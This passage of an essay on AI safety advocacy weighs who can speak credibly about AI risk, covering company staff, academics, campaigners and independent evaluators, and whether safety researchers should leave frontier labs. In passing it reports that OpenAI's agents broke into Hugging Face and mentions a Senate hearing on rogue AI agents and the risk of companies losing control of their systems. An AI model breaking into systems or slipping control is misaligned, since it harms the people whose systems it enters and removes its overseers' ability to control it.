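Understaffed organisations may not want more applicants. Rodriguez warns readers they might apply and hear nothing back, because employers want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work. Employers seem to be short of experienced people rather than beginners. A professor or a former congressional aide may therefore be worth much more than the average recruit, and may justify more expensive outreach.

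The field can also grow without reaching new audiences. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". If a group's newcomers all have the same friends as its existing members, the group will soon run out of easy contacts, like the university in the worked example. One nurse or trade unionist might reach more new people than ten more programmers would.

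### What each group can say

Some outreach takes hardly any time but could lose the speaker a job. People who are independent of the AI companies therefore have an advantage in delivering some messages, even when an employee knows the subject better.

Company staff know the most about what is happening inside, but many feel unable to discuss it. When the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews about extinction risk, most of the speakers were former employees. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi writes that workplace culture is the main thing discouraging current staff from talking about the subject, though sometimes they also lack permission. Wiblin reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers and gave each a different reason. OpenAI later cited a more serious breach of trust but would not specify it, and the *Wall Street Journal* traced the firings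 to a leak investigation. Colleagues who don't know the actual reason may become more cautious. The summary of Wiblin's article in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) also lists "fresh clauses gagging staff" among that month's complaints about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Some employees are frank anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Few outside critics have put it more strongly. But Hubinger is a senior researcher and was giving an opinion. A junior employee who described an accident the company had not disclosed would be taking a larger risk.

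Academics are freer than company heads to judge the AI companies. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but offered no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Altman and Amodei spoke too, and Bengio thought their speeches were very similar to his. Company heads can warn about AI as well as a professor can, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their own promises are good enough. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, later signed a letter calling the companies' voluntary commitments insufficient and asking for an international body to set containment standards, according to The News' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*.

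LeCun did not sign. He blamed the recent incidents on engineering failures, not existential risk. Academic independence protects skeptics as well as people who are worried, so advocates can't expect more independent voices to mean more support. Some academics also have more independence than others. 80,000 Hours thinks well-established professors with tenure could write influentially about AI safety, while early-career academics would probably hurt their job prospects by switching to it.

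Campaigners can ask for things that would put an AI company out of business. According to thezvi, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger before he sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence. Soon after Coxon, an insider, resigned, Soares arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six came, asking questions such as how much time was left. Soares could spend his days answering such questions because this was now his job. But campaigners usually don't know what is happening inside a company unless someone tells them, and a group that relies on worried donors has a reason to sound worried.

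Independent evaluators try to combine access to AI companies with freedom to criticise them. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains why he joined METR, which tests how safe the companies' systems are. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports Benton's warning that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Benton also wants companies to disclose their progress towards self-improving AI, report accidents and near-misses, and let independent assessors check that they meet minimum standards. METR's president and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. However, Rodriguez notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have only recently started letting independent evaluators see what they are doing. Evaluators may worry that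 harsh criticism will end their access as long as it depends on the companies' permission, so a law guaranteeing access would help.

The companies are also hiring people to talk about safety. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reports that soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company advertised for someone to help explain its safety work, including the uncertainties, to the public. That person could do the job honestly and would have information that campaigners lack. But readers have good reason to check what a company says about its own safety, so independent spokespeople are still needed just as much.

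### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (8 October 2026), Bengio appealed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public and may have good reasons to stay.

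Bengio also invited readers to join groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that will follow human safety instructions. LawZero has no shareholders, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio has an interest in researchers taking his advice, but LawZero also makes the advice more practical, because researchers who leave a company need somewhere to go. In November he again urged company researchers to reconsider their work, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Anthropic had just gone public, which made many of its employees millionaires and gave them another motive to think well of the company.

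Other people have given different advice, though not in reply to Bengio. Zabel thinks how company employees use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there, and Rodriguez adds that it will matter only until AI can do their jobs. Wiblin wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak out. He advised them, two weeks after Bengio's letter, to ask whether their current project was still their best chance to delay self-improving AI or make it less dangerous, and to move immediately if it wasn't. For some, this could mean moving to another team at the same company.

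Nearly a year before Bengio's letter, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had moved in the opposite direction. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explained why he was taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. Readers can't tell whether the staff asked for changes, but they don't have to wonder whether Anthropic approved Bengio's letter.

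Whether someone should leave an AI job depends partly on what the job is. Robert O'Callahan worked at Google on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and resigned because he thought AI was progressing too fast. Even if Google could replace him, he stopped doing work he thought was harmful. A safety tester who leaves gives up work that may be useful, and the replacement may be less careful.

Whether a worried researcher should resign also depends on how many others have left. Coxon's resignation got enormous attention, but Rai, reporting on Benton only a few days later, already called him "another" Anthropic researcher. Each further resignation will probably attract less notice, while each worried person who stays becomes more valuable because there are fewer of them. Wiblin thinks companies give way to criticism partly because they fear losing staff. If all the most worried researchers left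 together, the company would suffer the loss once but no longer have to fear their leaving, and it could then find the next complaint easier to ignore. Bengio may therefore be right that more people should leave, but that doesn't mean all of them should.

People who stay have to guard against letting love of their work lead them to play down the danger, as Bengio says he once did. They could write down in advance what would make them resign, such as the company releasing a model that its own safety team had advised against, and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere. For those who leave, inside knowledge soon goes out of date. Benton can explain how Anthropic's safety team worked in August 2026, but by the end of 2027 he will have to ask someone who is still there.
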